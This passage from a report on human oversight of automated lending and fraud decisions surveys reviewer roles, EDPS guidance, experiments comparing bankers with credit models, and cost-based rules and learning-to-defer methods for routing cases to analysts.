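The other five roles do not prevent a wrong refusal by themselves. A person in a *justificatory* role gives reasons, which may help the courier contest the decision later. A person in a *dignitary* role deals with her case to show her respect. This may matter to her even if she is still refused, but it can also make a bad decision easier to accept. A *stand-in* is there to show that the organisation has done something about the risks of automation, and a *warm body* is there to preserve a human job.

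The remaining role, *accountability*, can be legitimate or abusive. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person may fairly answer for a decision if they had the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Without these, the person is what other researchers call a "liability sponge", who takes the blame. If this also shields the system and its builders, the person is a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

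What a reviewer needs depends on their role. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who justifies decisions must understand them but needs no power over them. A liability sponge only has to be present. The clerk who has eight seconds, a name, a score and a red bar can fill that role but hardly any other.

Züger and colleagues argue that the list misses two things they found in German banks. The first is the yellow light, which means the software is uncertain and hands the case to an analyst. The software has not broken down, and it has given no verdict for the analyst to correct, so they widen the resilience role to cover these handovers. The second is a case that lies outside what the system can process. They add a *special case handling* role for a person who recognises such a case and settles it another way.

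Their best example is a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The money would easily cover the gap, but the rating system could not represent this, so it would have treated him as having no income and recommended refusal every time.

One could call this situational correction, which is already on Crootof and colleagues' list, but the difference affects how the process should be designed. Reviewers need an override button to make a correction and a manual route to handle a special case. Who starts the review also matters, because software can refer a case only for the kinds of uncertainty it was built to detect. Nothing in the man's file was uncertain by its rules, so he depended on a person noticing him.

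### What makes the review real

The study found seven factors at the level of the people involved:

- contact with applicants;
- freedom to decide;
- understanding of the system;
- incentives;
- the bank's attitude to errors;
- experience;
- the reviewer's view of the profession.

Seven more factors concern the technology, including data quality, the interface, the routes for escalating a case and the handling of system errors. Züger and colleagues do not rank the factors or estimate their effects. But a bank decides many of the factors when it sets up a review.

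The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, collected practical measures in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It turned many of them into a self-assessment list in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Neither document is binding on banks, and much of the evidence behind them comes from medicine, aviation and public services.

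Banks first have to choose when the analyst sees the rating. In the German process it arrives with the rest of the file, so the analyst reads everything else with the rating in mind. The EDPS suggests that, where time allows, reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the system's output. In the courier's case, the analyst would read the accounts, write "approve" or "refuse" with a reason, and only then open the rating. The bank would also learn how often analysts change their minds after seeing the rating. The analyst's first decision would still not be fully independent, because the analyst already knows from the yellow light that the case is borderline.

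One reviewer can influence another in the same way. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which one person checks another's decision, from parallel review, in which two people decide without knowing each other's answer. An analyst who receives the adviser's recommendation with the file is not reviewing the case independently.

When the analyst does open the rating, it should come with an explanation. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) note in *Explaining Explainability* that explanations can help a reviewer judge whether the reasons for a score are plausible, and so whether to follow it. They distinguish local explanations, which cover one person's score, from global ones, which cover the model's behaviour across many people. The analyst could use both. A local explanation might show that the courier's average income pulled her rating down, and a global one might show that the system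 usually rates people low in their first years of self-employment.

An explanation of the rating can cover only the information the system used. If the form had no field for a signed contract, the contract will not appear among the reasons, however clear they are. A bank could deal with this by listing on the same screen what the system did not receive. The EDPS also warns that a simple, coherent explanation may make people trust a wrong output more.

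The colours of a display can also push an operator to accept a decision hastily, according to the EDPS, and German banks present their recommendations as traffic lights. The EDPS wants interfaces that give reviewers enough detail without overloading them. Its checklist also includes confidence scores, which estimate how reliable an output is. These would not have helped the man with the severance payment, because a system can give a high score to a wrong assessment of someone's circumstances.

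If confirming a decision takes one click and overriding it takes a page of text, a tired reviewer has a reason to confirm. A bank could instead ask for two sentences in both cases. Under the EDPS checklist, organisations should write the right to override into the reviewer's task description, make the override button easy to reach, and record and analyse every override. They should also have a tie-breaking procedure for when a reviewer disagrees with a colleague or with a highly confident system.

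Records can also frighten reviewers, as they did in the Polish employment offices. Much depends on how managers use them. The EDPS recommends looking for the root cause of a failure instead of a person to blame, and letting operators halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a wider fault.

Wrongly approving a loan and wrongly refusing one also harm different people. Züger and colleagues point out that a bank can check only the loans it grants. Suppose an analyst handles 100 borderline applicants, 90 of whom would repay. If the analyst approves them all, the bank records ten defaults against the analyst. If the analyst refuses them all, it records no mistakes, because nobody finds out that 90 would have repaid. An analyst who answers personally for defaults therefore has good reason to refuse applicants like the courier, while one with a target for lending volume has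 a reason to approve too many, regardless of their ability to repay.

Analysts' time is the largest cost of a review. The interviewees said that risk analysts usually make one or two decisions a day. At an average of 1.5 a day over 220 working days, an analyst decides 330 cases a year, so a bank with 10,000 yellow lights a year would need about 30 analysts. This pace may suit a large mortgage, but a bank is unlikely to spend most of a day on a €12,000 kitchen loan. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during reviews, and breaks for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions, but it does not specify how many minutes a review should take.

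Reviewers also need to know what kind of system they are reviewing. Several of the bank employees in the German study could not accurately explain how theirs worked. One thought it was probably AI, and others greatly overestimated its abilities. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary from HIIG, the researchers' institute in Berlin, warns that staff who don't understand the system may either accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

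The EDPS proposes training operators in the system's limits, the steps for taking back control and the criteria for a good decision. It also proposes showing them cases where the system failed, and cites research in which seeing failures during training reduced automation bias. The severance case would be good training material for a bank. The checklist adds regular tests in which operators decide without the system, to check whether they still can.

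### The courier's yellow light

The courier's SCHUFA score is good, but her income is slightly too low for the bank's affordability rule. Because these results conflict, the light turns yellow. A five-year loan of €12,000 at 7% would cost her €238 a month. The software averages her income over the past twelve months. After business costs, she earned €1,100 a month for the first six months and €2,600 a month for the last six.

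The analyst asks what changed halfway through the year. The courier sends a contract with a medical laboratory that began six months ago, runs for two years and brings in €1,500 a month after costs. The analyst also knows that nobody deducts tax from a self-employed person's earnings, and that people new to self-employment may not yet have received their first full tax bill, so the analyst allows €400 a month for tax.

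| Monthly amount | Software | Analyst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income after business costs | €1,850 | €2,600 |
| Tax to set aside | not included | €400 |
| Household spending | €1,700 | €1,700 |
| Left before the loan payment | €150 | €500 |
| Left after paying €238 | −€88 | €262 |

The software calculated the average correctly, but the year it covers combined two different situations, and only the second is likely to continue. The software also left out the tax, an error in the courier's favour that a reviewer looking only for reasons to help her would have missed.

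The courier's contract with the laboratory has eighteen months left and the loan would run for sixty, so the contract alone doesn't show that she could repay it. Without the laboratory, her income would fall back to about €1,100 a month, too little for her household spending even without a loan. The analyst can ask whether the laboratory usually renews its contracts and whether she has other customers waiting. If the answers are convincing, the analyst can approve the full amount. If not, the bank could offer an option that a traffic-light rating doesn't include, a loan of €4,000 over eighteen months at about €235 a month, which she could repay before the contract ends.

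Another analyst might refuse her because of a courier who defaulted last year. An adviser in the German study said he heard similar reasoning from his credit department, which turned down customers because "sector X" had once produced a default. The software has neither the contract nor the analyst's memory of the courier, but the contract is evidence about this applicant that a colleague can check. The memory is a claim about couriers in general, and the bank's records of thousands of loans are a better guide to that than one analyst's experience. Asking for a written reason makes the difference visible, because the file will show whether the analyst wrote "contract runs for another eighteen months" or "we had trouble with a courier."

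The bank can also use the same written reasons to find out what its form leaves out. If analysts keep approving newly self-employed people because of signed contracts, the bank should add a field for contracts and change the rule that averages a year's income. The EDPS holds that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be used until its owner has fixed it. Repeated corrections of the same mistake are a sign of such a fault, and the mistake has probably also harmed applicants with a red light, whose files no analyst read. A steady flow of yellow lights is not necessarily a sign of a fault, because the bank designed the system to pass doubtful cases to analysts.

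## What experiments show about people who review automated decisions

The courier's analyst caught a mistake by the software, but real reviewers also overrule software that was right. Lending is well suited to studying which happens more often, because repayments eventually show whose judgement was better.

Studies often mix three questions about reviewers: whether they make decisions more accurate on average, whether they catch the rare serious error, and whether they make outcomes fairer. A reviewer can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a reviewer who corrects many small misjudgements about income may still miss the one file in a thousand where the software has confused two applicants, and a reviewer who would catch that file may be too generous to applicants from their home town.

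### Too much trust and too little

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. In the data, automation bias shows up as machine errors that the reviewer approves, and algorithm aversion as correct decisions that the reviewer overturns.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 loan decisions right. A reviewer who catches half of the ten mistakes adds five correct decisions, but if the same reviewer also overturns five of the 90 correct ones, the gain is gone. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. Review then improves accuracy only if

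*c × e > f × (1 − e).*

The more accurate the model, the smaller the share of its correct decisions a reviewer can wrongly overturn before review adds more errors than it removes. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who catches half of its errors can wrongly overturn at most 5.6% of its correct decisions. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the limit is about 1%.

In an experiment at a large German savings bank, described in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave 27 experienced bankers the final say over a model's advice on whether to invest in personal loans. The loans had already ended, so the researchers knew which borrowers had defaulted. Each banker judged ten loans from the same seven facts that the model used, then saw the model's risk rating and judged them again. They could earn €10 for a correct recommendation.

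After seeing the model's rating, the bankers moved towards it, and their final recommendations matched the model's in 70% of cases. They were right 3 percentage points less often than the model, a gap that could be due to chance. Because every recommendation was a yes or a no, either the banker or the model was right whenever they differed. The figures therefore imply that in every 100 recommendations, the bankers corrected the model about 13 times and overrode it about 17 times when it was right. Their disagreements with the model were about as accurate as chance, although 27 bankers and 24 different loans make a small sample.

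The bank's customers nevertheless followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker had taken part, especially on risky loans. A further online experiment suggested that they felt more emotional trust in the source but did not believe the advice was more accurate. Knowing about the banker's involvement helped the customers because most of the advice was good, but it would presumably have made bad advice more persuasive too.

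Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua as a clear case of automation bias. Recruiters in the study screened CVs less well because they relied too heavily on a high-performing AI system, so a good model can make its reviewers less attentive.

### Where reviewers improved on the model

The largest improvement comes from an experiment at a microlending company in China. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) varied whether loan evaluators worked with a model, whether they saw the reasons for its output, and how much information they had about each applicant. A short file held 12 facts, such as income and past repayments, and a long one added about 60 more, including online shopping, phone use and visits to shopping centres or hospitals.

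W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) reports that, with the long file, 10.6% of loans defaulted when people decided alone, 5.2% when the model decided alone, and 3.1% when people decided with the model and its explanations. People did not improve on the model's result when they had the long file without explanations, or explanations without the long file. Lu and Zhang think the combination made evaluators reconsider the case, because they saw which facts had driven the output and connected them with others that the model had neglected.

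Reviewers can also lower a default rate just by refusing more people, including some who would have repaid. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a related field experiment that looked at the disagreements more closely. People and the algorithm together again made better decisions than either alone. Lu said in an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals.

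According to Lu, the gains came from a small number of well-chosen corrections, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators did best when they disagreed because the algorithm's reasons were inconsistent. A hypothetical example is a refusal that lists a long record of punctual payments as a sign of risk. Showing evaluators the reasons hardly changed how often they disagreed, but it helped them judge when to disagree. The two experiments share researchers and a similar design, so they are weaker evidence than two independent experiments would be.

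*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment on reviewers' discretion with 428 trade lenders, firms that let business customers pay for goods later. All subscribed to a service that uses a neural network to score each customer and recommend a credit limit. In December 2018 the researchers gave a random half of the lenders an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended limit, so that it could reflect their own expertise and private information.

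Over the next two months, missed payments fell by 13% more among lenders with the slider than among the others. Nearly all of the improvement came from private companies without a social media account, about which the model had little information. The slider made no clear difference for public companies or for private ones with an account. It made payment records worse for customers that several suppliers were competing for. Orders also grew much more for lenders with the slider, so some may have accepted late payers to win business.

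This is good evidence that discretion can help, because the slider was assigned at random. But lenders without the slider could also depart from the model's limits, and many had long done so. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less. The main measure of default included bills that were only a few days late. Costello and colleagues did not register their subgroups in advance, so the result for obscure companies is less certain than the overall result.

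### Where they made it worse

A lending company in the Chinese province of Zhejiang let a model make all its loan decisions from 2021 until mid-2023, then brought loan officers back. One reason was a new cap on interest rates, which limited how much the company could charge risky borrowers. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 small-business loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024. The model recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then spoke to the applicant online for about half an hour and settled the terms.

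On average, the officers' decisions increased profit by 0.2% of the amount lent, compared with the researchers' estimate of profit under the model's terms. The officers reduced profit on about 43% of the loans, and their worst decisions lost more than their best ones gained.

Even the small average gain is doubtful. The officers approved credit limits 27% higher on average than the model recommended, and the researchers had to assume that a borrower would have been just as likely to default on a smaller loan. If bigger loans are harder to repay, the estimate overstates the gain from the officers' decisions.

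Officers did better when their notes recorded information the model could not easily process, such as support from the borrower's family or the story behind an odd cash flow. They did worse with borrowers from their home town and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. These conflicts between an officer's interests and the company's were associated with a loss of roughly 0.6% to 1% of the amount lent, several times the average gain.

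Fatigue and algorithm aversion were also associated with lower profits. Officers added less value in the busiest hours of the day and around public holidays. They also added less when they asked borrowers for figures that the model had already analysed, which the researchers treat as a sign of distrust in the model. One officer told them that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model."

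In July 2024 the company began explicitly including the quality of approved loans in its evaluations of officers. After that, personal ties and approval targets harmed decisions less and information from interviews became more useful, but fatigue and distrust of the model harmed decisions more. Holding officers accountable for bad loans may therefore also make them more willing to overrule good advice from the model.

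An American car lender provides the largest comparison of people with software. After launching an automated system in 2013, it sent each application at random either to the system or to an underwriter, the employee who decides whether to lend and on what terms. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, analysed about two million applications and the 140,000 loans that resulted. The system's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the underwriters' loans, and their default rate was 6.8% lower, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. Some of the extra profit came from the system's interest rates, which averaged 0.44 percentage points higher.

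The gap was much wider where underwriters had a reason to be lenient. The lender had restrictions on lending risky borrowers more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters were competing with other lenders, and they could still make these borrowers an attractive offer just below that threshold. Among loans just below it, the default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower for the system's loans than for the underwriters'.

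Nobody in this experiment reviewed the system's decisions, so it is evidence about replacing people and only indirectly about supervising software. It does show how a reviewer with the wrong incentive may behave.

### Missing facts and complicated facts

The trade-credit and car-loan studies seem to conflict. Costello and colleagues found that discretion helped with the customers who were hardest to assess. In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, underwriters matched the software on simple, low-risk loans but did worse than it as the loans became riskier and more complex.

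The two sets of cases are hard for different reasons. An obscure private company is hard to assess because the model lacks facts that a supplier may have picked up in conversation. For a car buyer with a low credit score and heavy debts, the facts are known but combine in complicated ways, and software is better at combining them than people are. The courier's case was hard because of missing information, since the analyst obtained a contract that the software had never received.

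Earlier research on loan officers working without AI fits this explanation. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, found that officers could use only a few of the figures that were useful to a machine-learning model. They concentrated on striking ones, such as a sudden jump in cash flow, but used them as red flags to decide where to ask questions. An officer who can telephone the applicant can get new evidence by following up on such a warning, while one who sees only the screen has to reinterpret numbers that the model has already weighed.

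Reinterpretation sometimes helps, as it did with the long files in China. In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) found something similar in loans made between 2007 and 2020 through LendingClub, an American platform that selected some borrowers at random for human verification. The reviewers raised interest rates even for borrowers whose credit profiles were identical to those of others, and these increases helped predict defaults beyond what the algorithm's rate alone could. The researchers attribute this to people processing the same information differently, perhaps with more caution. Raising rates is a weak form of prevention, because a higher rate does not help a struggling borrower repay, and borrowers who would have repaid anyway also pay more.

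Explanations alone are not a dependable remedy either. Yang and colleagues cite research by Bauer and others in which people adjusted their judgments too far towards a model's predictions, particularly when the predictions came with explanations. In the Chinese experiments, evaluators had both the reasons and enough other information to check them.

These findings favour a reviewer who can obtain facts that the model lacks, sees its reasons, rarely overrules it and gains nothing personally from which way the decision goes. The savings bank's employees had a financial incentive to be accurate, but their disagreements with the model may have achieved so little because they saw only the seven facts the model used and its risk rating, not its reasons.

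### Whether reviewers correct discrimination

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a model that discriminated (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany.

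The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already played a game. In the lending version, each received the equivalent of €4.30, saw it triple, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers trained two models to predict who would repay well: a fair model that ignored gender and nationality, and one that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The hiring version used a test of adding up numbers instead of repayment.

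Each professional then chose between two applicants twelve times, with advice from one of the models or none, and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. The screen showed the model's grade for every characteristic. The researchers told professionals with the discriminatory model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed neither model very closely. Even when the advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

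This limited influence still changed who benefited. Participants somewhat favoured women when they had no model, showed no such preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the discriminatory one. Reviewers rejected nearly half of the advice, yet its bias still affected their decisions, so a high override rate does not prove that reviewers are protecting applicants from a biased model.

The participants also had their own biases. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italians, and the fair model did not remove this bias. In a summary of the experiment, EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

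Accuracy also conflicted with fairness. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the model they were given, even the discriminatory one. A bank that rewarded its reviewers only for accurate predictions would therefore give them a reason to discriminate. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model.

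In the Chinese microloan experiment, by contrast, reviewers reduced a gender gap. The model had treated online gaming as an important sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men because they play more. Reviewers who saw this explanation alongside about 70 facts about the applicant tended to rethink the case, and the gap shrank. The European participants had only six facts, all of which the discriminatory model had already graded, and could not ask for more. They also had only a few euros at stake, so their experiment cannot show how they would treat a real applicant at work.

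### Rare and serious errors

Average default rates are a poor measure of whether a reviewer would notice that two files had been mixed up or that a data feed had suddenly begun recording every income as zero. If such an error affected one decision in 1,000, the 270 recommendations in the German savings bank experiment would probably include none. The 18,490 Chinese small-business loans would include about 18, but their effect would be too small to detect among thousands of ordinary gains and losses.

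A serious error can also affect every file at once, as when a crisis makes past data a poor guide to the future. In the Bank for International Settlements working paper *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi (2025) examined how Italian banks treated their business customers in 2019 and 2020, before and after Covid-19 arrived. The data cover 124 banks and 170,645 firms. Nine of the banks used AI in credit scoring at the start of 2019, and 14 did by the end of 2020.

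During the crisis, banks without AI scoring improved terms for the firms they had known longest, lending them 1.36% more at interest rates 0.09 percentage points lower. Banks with AI scoring did not significantly change how they treated such clients. But they had offered long-standing clients better terms before the crisis, and in 2020 the two groups' terms were statistically indistinguishable. These results therefore do not show that bankers who knew a firm could judge it better than software could after one very bad quarter. The study also compares whole banks, without recording whether anyone reviewed a particular loan.

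These studies therefore differ in how much they can reveal about preventive oversight.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Bearing on prevention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Costello and colleagues | Lenders with more and less discretion | Direct, for late payments over two months |
| Lu and Zhang | People, a model, and both together | Direct, for defaults on approved loans |
| Chen and colleagues | Officers' terms and the model's | Partial; the officers acted in time, but the model's results are estimates |
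| Yang and colleagues | Bankers' advice and the model's | Accuracy only; the loans had already ended |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Fair advice, discriminatory advice and none | Agreement and bias, in a game for small sums |
| Jansen and colleagues | Underwriters and software | Indirect; nobody reviewed the software |
| Gambacorta and colleagues | Banks with and without AI scoring | Indirect; no data on reviewers |

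Several of the systems are also old. The car lender's system dates from 2013, and the slider experiment ended in early 2019. Newer models may make fewer errors, which would leave reviewers with fewer mistakes to correct and more correct decisions that they could wrongly change. The software in these experiments mostly produced scores, grades or loan terms. A reviewer who checks a credit report written by a language model also has to judge whether fluent sentences are true, so the rates of agreement and correction in these experiments may not apply to that task.

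None of the experiments in the table planted rare, serious errors to see who would catch them. If one file in 1,000 contained such an error, researchers would need about 30,000 ordinary files to see how reviewers handled 30 of them. Planting the errors takes far fewer files, and the Dutch data protection authority suggests that organisations do this with their own reviewers. Reviewers may look harder than usual if they know they are being tested, so a bank would learn most by mixing the test files into an ordinary week's work.

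## Choosing which decisions reach a person

Reviewers' error rates also affect which cases are worth sending to them. A bank has to choose because it makes far more decisions than people could review. Pix, the instant payment system run by Brazil's central bank, processed 5.94 billion payments a month in 2025 (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, *PixSim*, 2026). Spending six minutes on each would take 594 million hours a month, which is full-time work for about 3.7 million people.

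Banks accepted customers' fraud claims for about one Pix payment in 18,000. Real fraud is more common because some victims never report it, but at the rate of accepted claims, someone checking payments at random would work for about a year before finding one case. Banks therefore need a rule for deferral, in which the software passes a case to a person instead of deciding it.

### What a review is worth

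Suppose the software estimates the probability *p* that a payment is fraudulent. The bank can pass the payment, block it or have an analyst review it. A missed fraud costs €900, a wrongly blocked payment €45 and a review €3. If the analyst never makes a mistake, the expected costs are:

- pass: *900p*
- block: *45(1 − p)*
- review: *3*

The bank should pick the cheapest option. Review costs less than passing when *900p* is more than 3, which means *p* is above about 0.33%. It costs less than blocking when *45(1 − p)* is more than 3, which means *p* is below about 93.3%. The bank should therefore review when *p* is between those two thresholds.

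Real analysts make mistakes. If the analyst catches 80% of frauds and wrongly blocks 5% of honest payments, the cost of a review becomes

*3 + 0.2 × 900p + 0.05 × 45(1 − p) = 5.25 + 177.75p.*

The range of fraud probabilities in which review saves money shrinks to between about 0.73% and 17.8%. The upper threshold falls furthest because this analyst lets one fraud in five through. For a payment with a 50% chance of being fraudulent, blocking costs €22.50 on average and reviewing costs €94.13.

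### When there are too few analysts

The bank may still have more payments in that range than its analysts can handle. The table compares three of them.

| Fraud probability | Pass | Block | Review | Saving from review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | €9.00 | €44.55 | €7.03 | €1.97 |
| 5% | €45.00 | €42.75 | €14.14 | €28.61 |
| 15% | €135.00 | €38.25 | €31.91 | €6.34 |

An analyst who has time to review only one payment should choose the one at 5%, even though the one at 15% looks more suspicious. Reviewing a payment saves the most at 4.76%, where passing and blocking it have the same expected cost.

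A bank that is short of analysts should therefore move both thresholds towards 4.76% until its staff can handle the number of reviews. It can do this by adding a charge to each review for the analyst's time, equal to the saving the bank gives up on the next-best case. A charge of €10 narrows the review range to 2.1–13.4%, and a charge of €20 narrows it to 3.5–8.9%. The charge should rise and fall with the length of the queue.

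Narrowing the range of payments that people review lets more frauds through and leads the software to block more honest customers without anyone looking at their payments. A lender that did the same with loan applications would issue more automated refusals, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts.

### Using the model's confidence

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trace the simplest deferral method to C. K. Chow's 1970 work. Under Chow's reject rule, software declines to decide a case when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of a referral divided by the cost of an error. If a referral costs a tenth as much as an error, the software decides only the cases where it has at least a 90% chance of being right. The rule assigns every referral the same fixed cost, as in the example with the perfect analyst,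 and ignores how well the person will decide the case.

It also depends on calibrated probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among all the payments it rates at 2%, about 2 in 100 turn out to be fraudulent. A model can rank payments perfectly by risk and still be badly calibrated. If all its estimates are a quarter of the true figure, a payment with a true risk of 2% gets an estimate of 0.5% and passes without review. The expected cost of passing it is €18, while a review would have cost €8.81.

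To check calibration, engineers group cases with similar estimates and compare each group's average estimate with the share of its cases that were fraudulent. The average gap is called the expected calibration error.

### Learning who is more likely to be right

In 2018 David Madras and colleagues criticised the reject rule for ignoring the reviewer's performance and proposed *learning to defer*. This method trains the router, the software that assigns each case, on both the model's past errors and the reviewer's. In later versions for teams of reviewers, the router estimates how likely the model and each reviewer are to be right about each case, and assigns it to the one with the best chance.

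Suppose the model is 70% likely to be right about a payment, but analysts get only 60% of such payments right. A reject rule with a 90% cut-off would send the payment to an analyst, while learning to defer would leave it to the model. If the model is 92% likely to be right and a specialist in hijacked accounts is 98% likely to be right, only learning to defer would send the payment to the specialist. Engineers give expensive mistakes more weight in training when they want to reduce costs rather than the number of errors.

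Some methods train the model and the router together and do not penalise the model for errors on cases that go to people, so the model can specialise in the cases it keeps. Alves and colleagues advise against this in practice, because the model ends up weakest on the cases people normally handle. If half the analysts are ill, the model has to decide those cases too.

A router without workload limits could send every case to the best analyst. Alves and colleagues propose DeCCaF, a method that groups cases into batches and looks for the best allocation of each batch, given how many cases each person can take. Suppose two alerts arrive and two analysts have time for one each. The senior analyst has a 95% chance of being right about alert A and a 90% chance on alert B. The junior analyst has a 90% chance on A but only 60% on B. A router that works through the alerts in order gives A to the senior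 and B to the junior, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the assignments raises this to 1.80.

A router can also choose what evidence to obtain. In an example from *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), a bank can pay for an account's recent transactions or for a report on device activity, and must choose before seeing either. Two models make the decisions in this example. The choice of evidence could matter even more for people, who did best in the lending experiments when they had facts the model lacked or had neglected.

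### Tests with simulated analysts

To compare these methods fairly, researchers need to know what every analyst would have decided on every case. Banks rarely have such records, because usually only one analyst handles each alert. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) therefore simulated 50 analysts reviewing applications to open bank accounts. The applications were also artificial, generated from anonymised real ones. Most of the paper's researchers worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

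Each simulated analyst's chance of error depends on the details of the application. Some analysts follow the model's score closely, and others are more likely to wrongly reject older applicants. The researchers varied how many cases the team could take, and in some tests half the analysts were absent. They weighted a wrongly rejected applicant at about one-nineteenth of a missed fraud, close to the ratio of €45 to €900 in the worked example.

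| Method, with the full pool of analysts | Total cost of errors |
| --- | --- |
| Model alone | 918 |
| Reject the highest 5% of scores, send the next highest to random analysts, accept the rest | 746–768 |
| Predict each analyst's errors and assign cases one by one | 773–790 |
| Predict each analyst's errors and assign the whole batch together | 765–789 |

The simple rule, which has the same three outcomes as the cost calculation, reduced the cost of errors by 16% to 19%. Predicting individual analysts' errors gave slightly worse results. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to show which analysts miss them. When all the analysts had more predictable habits, such as following the model's score, assigning the whole batch together beat the simple rule. No method solved the fairness problem. With the full pool, all of them wrongly rejected honest applicants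 in one age group about three times as often as in the other.

DeCCaF did better in a later test on the same kind of applications, with nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and beat a rival learning-to-defer method in five of six scenarios, with no clear winner in the sixth. In one scenario with a cost ratio like that of the worked example, errors cost 4.58 per 100 alerts with the model alone, 4.0 with alerts assigned at random to the team and the model, and 3.4 with DeCCaF. About half of the improvement therefore came from using the team at all. The researchers had also designed the analysts to do better on average than rejecting every alert, which favored the team.

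No method was best overall on a later version of the dataset either. In *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed significantly depending on which analysts were available. They also found that the simulated analysts resembled real experts in consistency and in how often they agreed with each other. Even so, a bank would have to test a router on its own staff before relying on it.

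According to a seminar summary by Télécom Paris, IBM found that an algorithm is counterproductive if its performance is below 70%, and that human intervention makes results worse if the algorithm's performance is above 80%. These cut-offs presumably depend on the people and the task. For example, an analyst who is right 95% of the time could still improve on a model that is right 85% of the time.

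### Where routing fails

A router that relies on the model's confidence will miss the model's confident errors. For example, a German bank's rating system would have refused the man with the severance payment every time, and a fraud model could confidently pass a new kind of scam that looks like an ordinary rent payment. Reviewing a random sample of passed payments would reveal such errors in principle, but at one fraud in 18,000 payments and €3 a review, the bank would spend about €54,000 for each fraud in the sample. Complaints from victims also reveal errors and cost less, but they come after the money has gone.

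When conditions change, a model can make many confident errors at once. In the master's thesis *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson (2024) distorted a fifth of the test cases to imitate such changes. The model's expected calibration error was 5.6% on ordinary cases and 36.2% on heavily distorted ones, where its scores were no better than chance at telling fraudulent applications from honest ones.

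Pearson compared learning to defer with a reject rule that sent the cases least like the training data to people. When the data had changed only mildly and people could review 40% or 50% of the alerts, learning to defer performed better in 94% of scenarios. Under stronger changes, the reject rule performed better in 78%. Pearson also tested a combination that sent unfamiliar cases straight to people and used learning to defer for the rest. In one comparison under the strongest changes, the cost of errors per 100 alerts was 4.83 with the combination and 5.89 with learning to defer alone.

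Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) likewise argue for switching between deferral policies according to uncertainty. But the simulated analysts in the thesis were designed to be more accurate than the model on average, so the results provide little evidence of how well real analysts would recognise a fraud unlike any they had seen.

Analysts' reliability also changes over time. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates reviewers who make more mistakes as they tire, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a router that tracks changes in reviewers' reliability. Without such tracking, a router may keep sending difficult cases to a tired analyst in the evening because they did well that morning.

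Routing also distorts the evidence of analysts' skill. If the most skilled analyst gets the hardest cases, that analyst's error rate rises, and a manager who compares error rates may conclude that a weaker colleague is better. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases. The bank could use these cases to compare analysts fairly and to retrain the router.

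Learning to defer often needs a correct answer for each case that does not depend on the reviewer's decision, as Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*. Lenders have no such answer for the people they refuse, because they never find out whether those people would have repaid. An analyst who refuses every courier with a short credit record can therefore look faultless, and the router would send that analyst more couriers.

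A lender can find out whether the applicants it normally refuses would have repaid by approving a small random share of them. A payment provider can similarly let some suspicious payments through, but this is expensive. In the worked example, passing a payment with a 20% fraud probability costs €180 on average and blocking it costs €36, so each test costs an extra €144. Complaints about blocked payments provide some evidence for free, but a victim who still believes the fraudster may complain just as sincerely as a customer whose payment was legitimate.

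### Uncertainty and stakes

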